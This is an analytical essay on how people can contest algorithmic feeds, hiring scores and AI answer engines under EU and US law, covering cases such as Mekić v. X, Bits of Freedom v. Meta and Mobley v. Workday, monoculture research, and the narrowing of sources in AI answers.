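Platforms sometimes make a person's posts harder to find without telling them, a practice that users call shadow banning. The Dutch legal scholar Danny Mekić took X to court over it. In October 2023 he criticised an EU proposal to detect images of child sexual abuse, and other users then told him they could no longer find his account in X's search suggestions. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, reports that X answered Mekić's emails with a general policy statement, and that its lawyers confirmed only in January 2024, after X had lifted the restriction, that his posts on the proposal had triggered it.

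In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X should have given Mekić, a user whose visibility in search it had restricted, reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which covers such restrictions. The judge rejected X's argument that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service, noting that Mekić's 20,000 or so followers were a tiny share of X's 64 million users, so being found by strangers mattered. Mekić won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the period of the restriction.

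He also used the GDPR to demand the data X held about him. X released notes from its internal moderation system but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and decided passage by passage what X had to disclose. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X had to show him most of the labels it had attached to his account, including those for spam and unsuitable content, because it could name only general risks of disclosing them. X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since bot operators could use the times to work out how fast its systems respond. The ruling came in April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction.

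Mekić could win because removal from search works much like a refused loan. The account either appears or it doesn't, anyone can check by typing the name, and X could restore it without removing anybody else. Demotion is a matter of degree. If the musician's weekly plays fall from 10,000 to 6,000, the platform may have demoted her, or listeners may have lost interest, or a more popular singer may have released an album. To tell which happened, she would need to know where her songs would have ranked without any demotion, and only the platform can work that out. Leerssen therefore expects users to need help from regulators, auditors and researchers.

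Article 17 also applies only when a platform restricts content as illegal or against its terms. If a song ranks low because the model predicts that people will skip it, the platform does not have to give the musician reasons. Without that limit, platforms would have to explain billions of placements a day. But the limit also lets a platform avoid giving reasons by changing a weight for everyone instead of penalising one account. For example, it can lower the score of all political posts without sending any politician a notice.

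The GDPR may offer another route. Leerssen mentions Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who won €27,279 from Meta for undisclosed limits on his visibility. The case rested on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so at least one court has treated lost visibility as serious enough for those rules to apply.

### Sellers and job applicants

Sellers on online marketplaces have had some rights over ranking since 2020, when the EU's platform-to-business regulation took effect. A marketplace must tell sellers the main factors that determine their ranking, why those factors matter more than others, and whether payment affects the ranking. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, and a seller who learns that delivery speed matters a lot still can't check how the marketplace measured hers. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would repeal the regulation.

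Competition law has gone further. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price comparison service at the top of search results while demoting rival services, the best placed of which appeared on average on page four. The Commission had to show only that Google applied a rule to its competitors but not to itself, without establishing which place each rival deserved. Contesting the rule worked, but it took 15 years from the British comparison site Foundem's complaint in 2009 to the EU Court of Justice's decision to uphold the fine in 2024.

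Job applicants can similarly argue that a ranking disadvantages a whole group. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs alleges that Workday's software discriminates by age, among other things. In May 2025 a federal judge let him notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join. Evidence about a whole group avoids the problem of the tenth candidate, because it doesn't depend on who should have been tenth on any one list. If seasonal workers make up half of the qualified applicants for 50 jobs but get only 100 of the 500 interviews, the employer has that gap to explain.

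In Europe, an applicant could also argue that the ranking itself was the decision. If a manager opens only the top ten of 200 files, the ranking alone has excluded the other 190 applicants. The SCHUFA ruling, which treats a score as an automated decision when others draw strongly on it, seems to fit that case well. It fits less well if the manager reads all 200 files and uses the order only as a guide. In either case, the applicant must know about the ranking to contest it.

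### What viewers can change

The Digital Services Act gives people who use feeds information and choice. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms, meaning the criteria that matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, such as a chronological feed.

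Meta offered non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram but put users back on the profiled version whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep users' choices and make the option easy to reach. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

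Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, more than two months after the election that made the case urgent. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and if it wins, it could return Dutch users to the version other Europeans have.

Meta's auditors at EY had missed the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes their finding, after inspecting Facebook, that the control was "directly and easily accessible". They had checked that the option existed, whereas the judges considered what happened to users who chose it. One complaint remains open even in the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom said that the non-profiled version lacked important functions, but neither court ruled on this because the group had made no legal claim about it.

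Very few people may use these options. An EU official said that 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed, according to the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság (*Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok*, 2026). But in a 2023 study of active American users of X, 24% were already using the chronological feed. That feed showed posts from accounts people had chosen to follow, while TikTok's alternative shows generally popular videos. The 0.2% is therefore weak evidence that everyone else likes the personalised feed as it is. They may only prefer it to an untailored feed, or not know about the alternative.

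Most people who want to change a feed try to steer it rather than contest it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well this works on TikTok's mobile app. They trained automated accounts to show interest in a topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare different behaviors from the same starting point. In the cooking test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". An account with no history would see about 4.75% as well.

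So the button works, at least for a user who presses it on every cooking video in a run of 200. Few people are that diligent, and TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press. Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five sports betting runs. It came back less often in accounts that had used the button. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, but a feed that treats one lapse as renewed interest is much worse for someone trying to stop gambling.

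The European Commission has made a similar complaint. In preliminary findings of 6 November 2026, it accused TikTok of breaching the Digital Services Act by leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including ones about sadness or body image. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*, a Romanian report, says the Commission found that the algorithm gives watch time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission suggested giving more weight to explicit choices and no longer using viewing time. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control. TikTok can still reply before the Commission decides on a fine.

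Some people give up on the controls. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants said they had stopped using an app or switched to another when recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One wanted to let the system "cool down". Others deliberately lingered on posts to teach the platform what they liked. They were influencing the output, but nobody at the platform had to consider whether their objection was right.

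### Effects that no single user can see

A viewer who is happy with his feed has nothing to contest, yet the feed may be changing what he and millions of others believe. Finding out whether it is requires comparing groups who see different rankings.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this without X's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Partisanship and hostility between parties did not change measurably.

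Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, who still appear in the chronological feed because people keep following them. If that is right, the option in Article 38 comes too late for most users, because it lets them leave the algorithm without undoing its influence. Another possible explanation is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed, a minority of about 1,200, are easier to influence than those who never left the default. X has also changed since 2023.

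*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative rankings. It ran for six months around the 2024 US election with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and a browser extension gave everyone else one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate or curious posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from 95 reputable sources. The other three favoured civil posts, posts that break political stereotypes, and posts likely to appeal to both parties, respectively.

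Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a small effect that was only just statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it had widened over two and a half years of rising polarisation. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a platform can't assume that a less divisive feed would reduce the time users spend on it.

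Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mostly in the groups that got extra news or posts that broke stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two changes that clearly reduced hostility. A viewer might have a fair complaint about that feed, and the public might also have good reason to keep it. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because people who post would adapt. They could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and their reported results do not cover how the new rankings affected the people whose posts moved down.

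Few members of the public can run such experiments, so the Digital Services Act assigns scrutiny to institutions. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes the duties of platforms and search engines that reach a tenth of the EU's population. They must assess and reduce the risks that their systems, including their algorithms, pose to elections, fundamental rights and people's wellbeing. They must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

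By late 2026 these duties had produced thousands of pages but few judgements about rankings. Scott and Jahangir found that many auditors declined to assess whatever the Commission or a national regulator was investigating, because they could not see the regulators' evidence. The audits are therefore least informative about the systems under investigation. Deloitte's audit of the online shop Shein left out seven areas, which partly concerned how Shein explains its recommender system and lets users change it. Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to see whether anything has improved.

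Access to data has been slow too. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request platforms' internal data to study these risks. That month the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data (IT-Online, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

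Some researchers study platforms without permission. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a community-informed audit, tested whether YouTube favours what its title calls colonial content. It ran automated accounts set to Kyrgyz on computers in Kyrgyzstan and recorded the videos that YouTube recommended. The Act gives researchers access to platforms' data only for studies of risks within the EU, so those who want to know how YouTube affects people in Kyrgyzstan may have to rely on methods like this. Because feeds are unstable, they would have to repeat the audit regularly.

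American law limits what the public can demand of a ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that the government may not impose its own idea of a balanced feed. This reasoning raises a serious objection to public control of rankings in any country, since a government that could order platforms to promote harmony could also order them to demote its critics. The objection is much weaker against audits and data access, which leave the order of the feed to the platform. The Court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that only respond to what users do.

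### Choosing among rankers

If no ranking is correct and governments shouldn't choose one, viewers could choose their own. In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed that outside companies, which they called middleware, filter and order content on the big platforms. The social network Bluesky already works somewhat like this. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's maker, whose server returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no limits on that list. Users can pin several feeds, swipe between them and drop any they dislike.

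Choice of this kind gives viewers much more power than a "not interested" button, because they can reject the whole ranking rule. It also makes them less dependent on any one company's goodwill, which on Pettit's view makes them freer. But it isn't full contestation, because a user who drops a feed doesn't have to say what is wrong with it, and its maker doesn't have to answer or change anything for the people who stay. Not having to give a reason is an advantage in matters of taste, since nobody should have to justify disliking cooking videos.

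People may not bother to use outside rankers. *Every Relevant Detail* endorses Fourcade and Healy's observation that the web's design allows a decentralised network, but most people prefer services that do the work for them, even if that means giving up control. Few people use TikTok's non-personalised feed, which fits that pattern, although outside feeds would give them better alternatives. Outside rankers also need information about their users, so a person who wants to escape profiling by one company may end up sharing data with several.

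Giving viewers more choice of feeds helps the people being ranked less than it helps the viewers. Suppose 100 feeds each have 1% of a musician's possible audience. If one drops her, she loses at most 1% and can look for listeners through the other 99. But if the platform's own feed keeps 95% and the others share the rest, a demotion there loses her nearly all of her audience, and the other feeds together can reach only 5%. She therefore benefits if many viewers choose different feeds, but she has no say in whether they do.

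She may also lose rights when an outside feed drops her. Article 17 obliges the company that hosts her songs to explain a restriction. The maker of an outside feed only returns a list and hosts nothing, so it is doubtful that the duty applies, and a hobbyist could hardly write to everyone the feed left out. Exempting such a feed seems reasonable if it has a few hundred users. But if one outside feed supplied most of a country's news or most of a profession's job candidates, the people it left out would have the same complaint they now have against the platforms, with less legal support.

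## How does the power to interpret information come to rest with a few AI systems?

Interpretive power is the ability to determine what information other people see, how it is categorized and what they take it to mean. If most of a country's news came through one ranking system, its maker would influence both who found an audience and how people understood the news. Editors, teachers and officials have always had some of this power. AI systems can concentrate it because many institutions adopt the same model, because one written answer replaces a list of sources, and because a few companies write the rules their models follow on disputed questions.

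### The power to classify

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe classification as a form of power that algorithms share with bureaucracies. States assigned surnames so that they could tax people, and grain buyers devised categories that favoured themselves over farmers. But people who know how an institution has classified them may grow into the category, dispute its boundaries or deny that they belong in it, and the institution may then adjust.

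Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely considered sex, race and neighbourhood. Redlining, the refusal to lend in poor and mostly Black areas, was visible on a map. When the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scores that estimate each person's risk. Farrell and Fourcade argue that the scores made it harder to contest a classification or to act together against it. Machine learning has made both harder still, since a model may use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. Such a system keeps adjusting its categories to people's behaviour, but nobody has to consider their objections.

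Redlining lasted for decades in plain view, so visibility alone was not enough to end it. But visibility did give people a common grievance, which the hotel cook lacks. Her bank's model may group her with thousands of strangers in an unnamed category.

### One model behind many decisions

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. If all ten banks in a market buy one vendor's model, that vendor's definition of a stable job applies to every borrower there. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can harm the institutions that adopt the shared model, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

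In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm gets a ranked list of candidates from either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. A randomly chosen firm hires the top candidate on its list, then the other hires the best remaining candidate on its own list.

Suppose that three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 4 to either firm. A recruiter ranks them correctly three times in four, and one time in four overlooks the best candidate and puts her last. The algorithm makes that mistake only one time in ten. If both firms use recruiters, nobody hires the best candidate only when both recruiters overlook her, which happens one time in 16. If both use the algorithm, its mistake is on both lists, so nobody hires her one time in ten. Each time that happens, the firms get the candidate worth 4 instead of the one worth 10, and lose 6. The average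 total value of the two hires is therefore:

two recruiters: 16 − 6/16 = 15.6

one shared algorithm: 16 − 6/10 = 15.4

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises the average value of a firm's hire from 7.8 to 8.2 if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 7.6 to 7.7 if its rival uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and the average for each falls from 7.8 to 7.7.

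Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy if the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm ranks less accurately. They prove only that some more accurate algorithm will make both firms worse off, not that every one will. In the example, an algorithm that overlooked the best candidate only one time in 20 would beat the two recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much value a somewhat different hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

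The applicants may have more to fear than the firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the same people getting a bad result from every institution they deal with. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants. The share of qualified applicants whom all five reject depends on whether the employers make their mistakes independently:

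independent mistakes: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%

one shared model: 0.2, or 20%

Of 100,000 qualified people who apply to all five employers, 32 are rejected by every one if the employers make independent mistakes, and 20,000 if they share a model. The average is one wrong rejection per person in both cases, and an audit of any single employer would find the same error rate. With independent mistakes, about two thirds of the applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them pass at another employer. With the shared model, four fifths are never wrongly rejected and the rest are rejected by all five. Bommasani and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the observed rate of complete failure by the rate that independent mistakes would produce, which gives 625 here.

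When five employers use the same vendor's model and a rejected applicant shows that it is wrong about people like her, the vendor can correct the mistake for all five at once. If the employers' errors were independent, she would have to win as many as five separate disputes. But a shared correction requires her to learn that the employers use the same vendor, and the correction has to reach the model. If one employer only overrules the result in her case, the other four will go on rejecting her.

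### How often the same people lose everywhere

Real hiring markets lie somewhere between the two cases. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, models trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real applicants. It uses records of about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them for any other job they applied for through the company. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software did not recommend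 4% for any of them. As a rough comparison, if each job had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, all ten would have rejected about one person in 6,000.

The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that screened applicants in different ways, and found about as many complete rejections as chance would produce. This makes it more likely that the single vendor caused the pattern at pymetrics.

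But pymetrics used more than 500 different models, so nobody was shut out completely if they applied widely enough. When the researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models, each applicant passed at least 52. A person would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the models had been independent. The study doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, and some of the people who failed repeatedly may have suited few of the jobs.

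Employers now use language models to screen applicants too, and even if they buy from different companies, their decisions may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models from ten developers pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded when at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate was about 20% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35.

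Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly what employers want. One candidate in each pair had to lose, so ten models that always agreed would have excluded half the candidates, however good their judgement was. The age gap is harder to defend, because the same profiles did worse when the graduation date implied an older candidate. An employer that tested only its own model could find a modest bias without learning that its competitors' models shared it.

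### *Mobley v. Workday*

The American lawsuit over Workday's hiring software now depends largely on whether many employers' decisions can be judged as one. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim since the judge let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40. According to Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, the plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to approve a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, arguing that the cost and complexity of the case would make individual lawsuits unrealistic. Their main argument, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that Workday applied the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide "in one stroke" whether it disadvantages protected groups. Duane Morris also reports that in June the judge allowed claims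 under California law from people who neither lived nor applied for work there, because the complaint alleges that Workday designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings that oppose the class action and ask the judge to break up the existing age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

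The last point would be a strong defence if it held across a large sample, because it would suggest that the software made no difference, but a handful of personal statements can't establish that. The argument about missing evidence is weaker still, since applicants can't see whether a program scored them, and Workday and its customers hold the records. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. If the plaintiffs can sue as a group, one judgment could affect screening at many employers. Otherwise, each applicant may have to contest each rejection separately, even if one design caused them all.

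### From a list of sources to one answer

An answer engine replies to a question with one written synthesis instead of a list of sources. Suppose a manager at the cook's bank asks one whether seasonal workers are a bad credit risk. The engine turns the question into a few searches and retrieves perhaps nine pages, including lenders' guides and a credit agency's blog but not a hospitality union's study. Then it summarises them. According to the guides, some seasonal workers fall behind in the months without work, but the engine writes that they "often" do. The framing comes partly from the question, which treats the workers as a risk and doesn't ask whether equal monthly repayments suit people who earn most of their money in summer. The union found that people who stay in one trade repay as reliably as anyone else. Because the engine didn't retrieve that study, the manager never learns this,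 even if every sentence in the answer has a link beside it.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) point out in *AI as Part of Self* that AI systems may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. A list of links also involves some of these steps, but it leaves the reader to open pages, notice that they disagree and decide which to believe.

Google makes both kinds of product, so they can be compared directly. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to its ordinary search, to the AI Overviews that appear above the ordinary results, and to its chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, only 18% of the sources used by either the overview or the ordinary results appeared in both, which is about the overlap between two lists of ten that share three sources. The AI products used popular, governmental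 and educational sites less than ordinary search did, and Google's own sites more. Overviews were also less likely to cite publishers that block Google's AI crawler, although they could still access those publishers' pages.

Google showed an AI overview for about half of a representative set of real queries, but for 93.8% of political ones. On politically and otherwise sensitive queries, a third of the overviews took a stance, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Taking a stance isn't always a fault, since some sensitive questions have a well-established answer. But the overviews did so about six times as often as Gemini, so how often answers take a stance depends a great deal on how Google designs the product.

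Other studies suggest that answer engines draw on a wider range of sources than ordinary search. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that fewer than half the links in Google's overviews were among the top ten ordinary results, and fewer than 60% among the top 100. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which five answer engines covered about as many topics as Google's ordinary results. A single engine can still draw on a narrow range of sources. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which compared overviews on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, found that showing several references did not necessarily mean the sources were diverse. The references may also be incomplete, because some engines visit pages that they don't cite, as *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) notes.

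### Which ideas drop out

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which ideas reach the reader, something that counting sources doesn't reveal. They asked models for climate solutions, using 64 versions of the question and collecting 50 answers to each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They compared eight families of open models before and after post-training. In the larger post-trained models, the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher than in the smaller raw models. An increase of that size would take a topic from 10% of answers to about 83%. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rare.

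On poverty and homelessness, post-training favoured retraining workers and a universal basic income over reforms to renting and pensions. Four newer commercial models mostly followed the climate pattern, but mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the older ones. Asking them to brainstorm before answering brought back some of the missing topics, and a model trained on climate questions kept more of those topics.

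The questions account for some of the narrowing, since many asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence. A person answering them would probably also mention renewable energy and leave out land reform. The models also answered without searching the web. But the raw and post-trained models answered the same questions, so the change between them is a real effect of training. Peter and colleagues also cite a study of 27 models whose answers contained a much narrower set of claims than the results of a basic web search.

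None of this shows that readers' opinions narrow as well. Grossman and colleagues compared sources without testing what readers came to believe, and Peter and colleagues studied only the models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which talking to a model changed people's political beliefs. In one, by Potter and colleagues (2024), 935 American voters discussed the presidential candidates with models that nobody had told to persuade them, and the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In another, by Costello and colleagues, people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20% after a model argued against it, and the effect lasted at least two months. A paragraph above search results might have much less effect than these conversations of several turns, but it reaches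 far more people, most of whom didn't ask for a discussion.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU designated ChatGPT, the largest answer engine, a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, which also gives OpenAI's figure. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet the duties on risk assessment, audits and researchers' data access that already bind the largest platforms.

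Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI must assess threats to media pluralism, among other risks. They think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. It is less clear whether the duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. OpenAI's user count includes only people who use search, but the Digital Services Act also requires companies to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one. This matters to the bank manager because an answer written without a search may have no list of sources for an auditor to inspect, although it reads the same.

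### The rules on disputed questions

A company also decides how its model should behave when people disagree. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec told models to describe the significant views on contested moral and political questions and generally not to take a side, with exceptions such as violations of fundamental human rights. The rule is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which questions are contested. If a company treats the credit risk of seasonal workers as a factual matter, its model will give the manager one answer, but if it treats the matter as disputed, the model will also describe the union's position. A company can make such decisions for hundreds of millions of conversations by changing a line in its rules, while a newspaper editor makes them for one paper. Some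 companies have invited the public to help write their rules.

Post-training turns rules of this kind into behaviour, and it can also make a model more persuasive. In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Post-training for persuasion increased the models' effect on opinion by up to 51%, more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The company that trains a model can therefore do more to shape opinion than a user who writes prompts for it.

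Models' answers also become part of what later models learn from. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote about 9% of American news articles in part or in full. Suppose that 70% of the writing on some question takes one view and 30% takes another, and that a model presents the majority view 90% of the time. If the model writes a fifth of the next generation's training text, the majority's share rises:

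0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74

The minority view falls from 30% to 26% without anyone changing their mind. A model trained on the new text may favour the majority even more. Peter and colleagues cite studies in which training on model-written text reduced variety, and others in which using models made people's writing more alike. Developers can weaken the loop by filtering out model-written text or buying new human writing. Answer engines may strengthen it by citing model-written pages, which earlier audits had not checked for, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026).

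### Whether concentration is new

Newspapers and broadcasters were concentrated too, and a few editors chose what most people read. Google has handled the great majority of the world's web searches for years, and Grossman and colleagues cite a finding that more than 97% of clicks go to the first page of results. The realistic alternative to an AI answer is often ten links that one company chose, of which the reader opens one or two. Farrell and Fourcade, who are critics of the technology companies, say that the older elite of professionals and experts was not disinterested either.

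Competition also widens the choice of models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and run it without its maker's permission, so a union could run a model that answers from its own research. That protects people from any one company's rules but does less to protect variety, since the ten models Bone and colleagues studied came from American, Chinese, French and Emirati developers and still agreed more with one another after post-training.

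Chatbots can also introduce people to views they would never have met. Someone who has read the same newspaper for 30 years can ask a chatbot for the best argument against the newspaper's position, then ask about that argument's weak points, which they can't do with a printed page. The fall in conspiracy beliefs in Costello's experiment is one example of what this can achieve. How many people use chatbots this way, and how many accept the first answer, are separate questions.

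Peter and colleagues reply that the internet had broken up the mass media's power to decide which topics the public thinks about, and that a few language models could centralise it again. Both sides may be right, because each person could know more while the public as a whole knows less. For example, 100 readers might each know three of the 20 arguments relevant to a question but, having read different things, know all 20 between them. After a year of using the same answer engine, they might each know the same five. Each reader would be better informed, but the group would have only those five arguments to draw on when making a decision.

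Studies of individual readers would miss that loss. A better test would randomly assign people to use an answer engine, an ordinary search engine or a set of news sites for several months, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's feeds. Researchers would then count how many arguments each person could name and how many the whole group could name. If answer engines raised both numbers, the worry about concentration would seem exaggerated, at least for public knowledge. If they raised only the first, the worry would be justified even though users were satisfied. Outsiders would also need to put the same questions to several engines every few months, since companies can change their rules between tests.

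### Contesting a summary

Suppose an employer asks an answer engine about the cook and reads that she has a history of missed payments. She may never find out, because nobody sends her a copy. If she does, she has to prove what the answer said, which is harder because AI overviews vary more between runs of the same query than ordinary search results do. Say she asks 50 times and the false claim appears in 12 of the answers. The company makes a change, and she asks another 50 times without seeing the claim. This suggests the change helped, but the claim could still be appearing in up to about 6% of answers, since n clean results can only rule out rates above roughly 3/n.

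How to correct the error depends on where it came from. If the engine copied it from a web page, she can ask the page's owner to fix it. If the model produced it from its training, there is no entry to delete, and the company may only be able to block certain answers about her. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The privacy group noyb relied on this in March 2025, when it complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his children. ChatGPT had since begun searching the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false data might remain inside the model. American law offers less help. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's libel claim against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it.

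A summary of an issue is harder to contest because it belongs to nobody in particular. The hospitality union could easily show that a sentence is false or that the linked page doesn't support it. To challenge an omission, it would need to show a pattern. It might ask about seasonal workers 200 times and find that the engine cited lenders' guides in 180 answers and the union's study in none. The company could fairly reply that a short answer must leave most things out. The union could then ask why those sources were selected, but there is no rule for what a balanced answer would contain. Framing is even harder to challenge, since the company can say that the user chose the question.

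The Digital Services Act's rights to reasons and appeals don't help here, because they protect people whose own posts or accounts a platform restricts. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) see this as a general weakness of laws built on individual transparency, contestation and redress. Such laws focus on violations of one person's rights and leave little room to contest how AI systems reorganise public discussion. The criticism is fair for the union's complaint but less so for the cook's, because she needs an individual right to correction.

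Wikipedia handles such disputes better in one respect, because a disputed sentence stays on one page, where anyone can see its history and the argument about it, and a correction reaches the next reader. An answer engine writes a new text for each user, so critics have no common text to argue over. A company could create one by publishing dated samples of its answers to common questions about health, elections or credit, along with the pages that the engine read but did not cite. Organisations could then file complaints about patterns in the answers, and the company would have to say whether it had changed anything. Marchal and colleagues at Google make a related proposal for technical systems that record where information came from. They also want AI agents to be falsifiable, so that people can check their claims and show when they are wrong.

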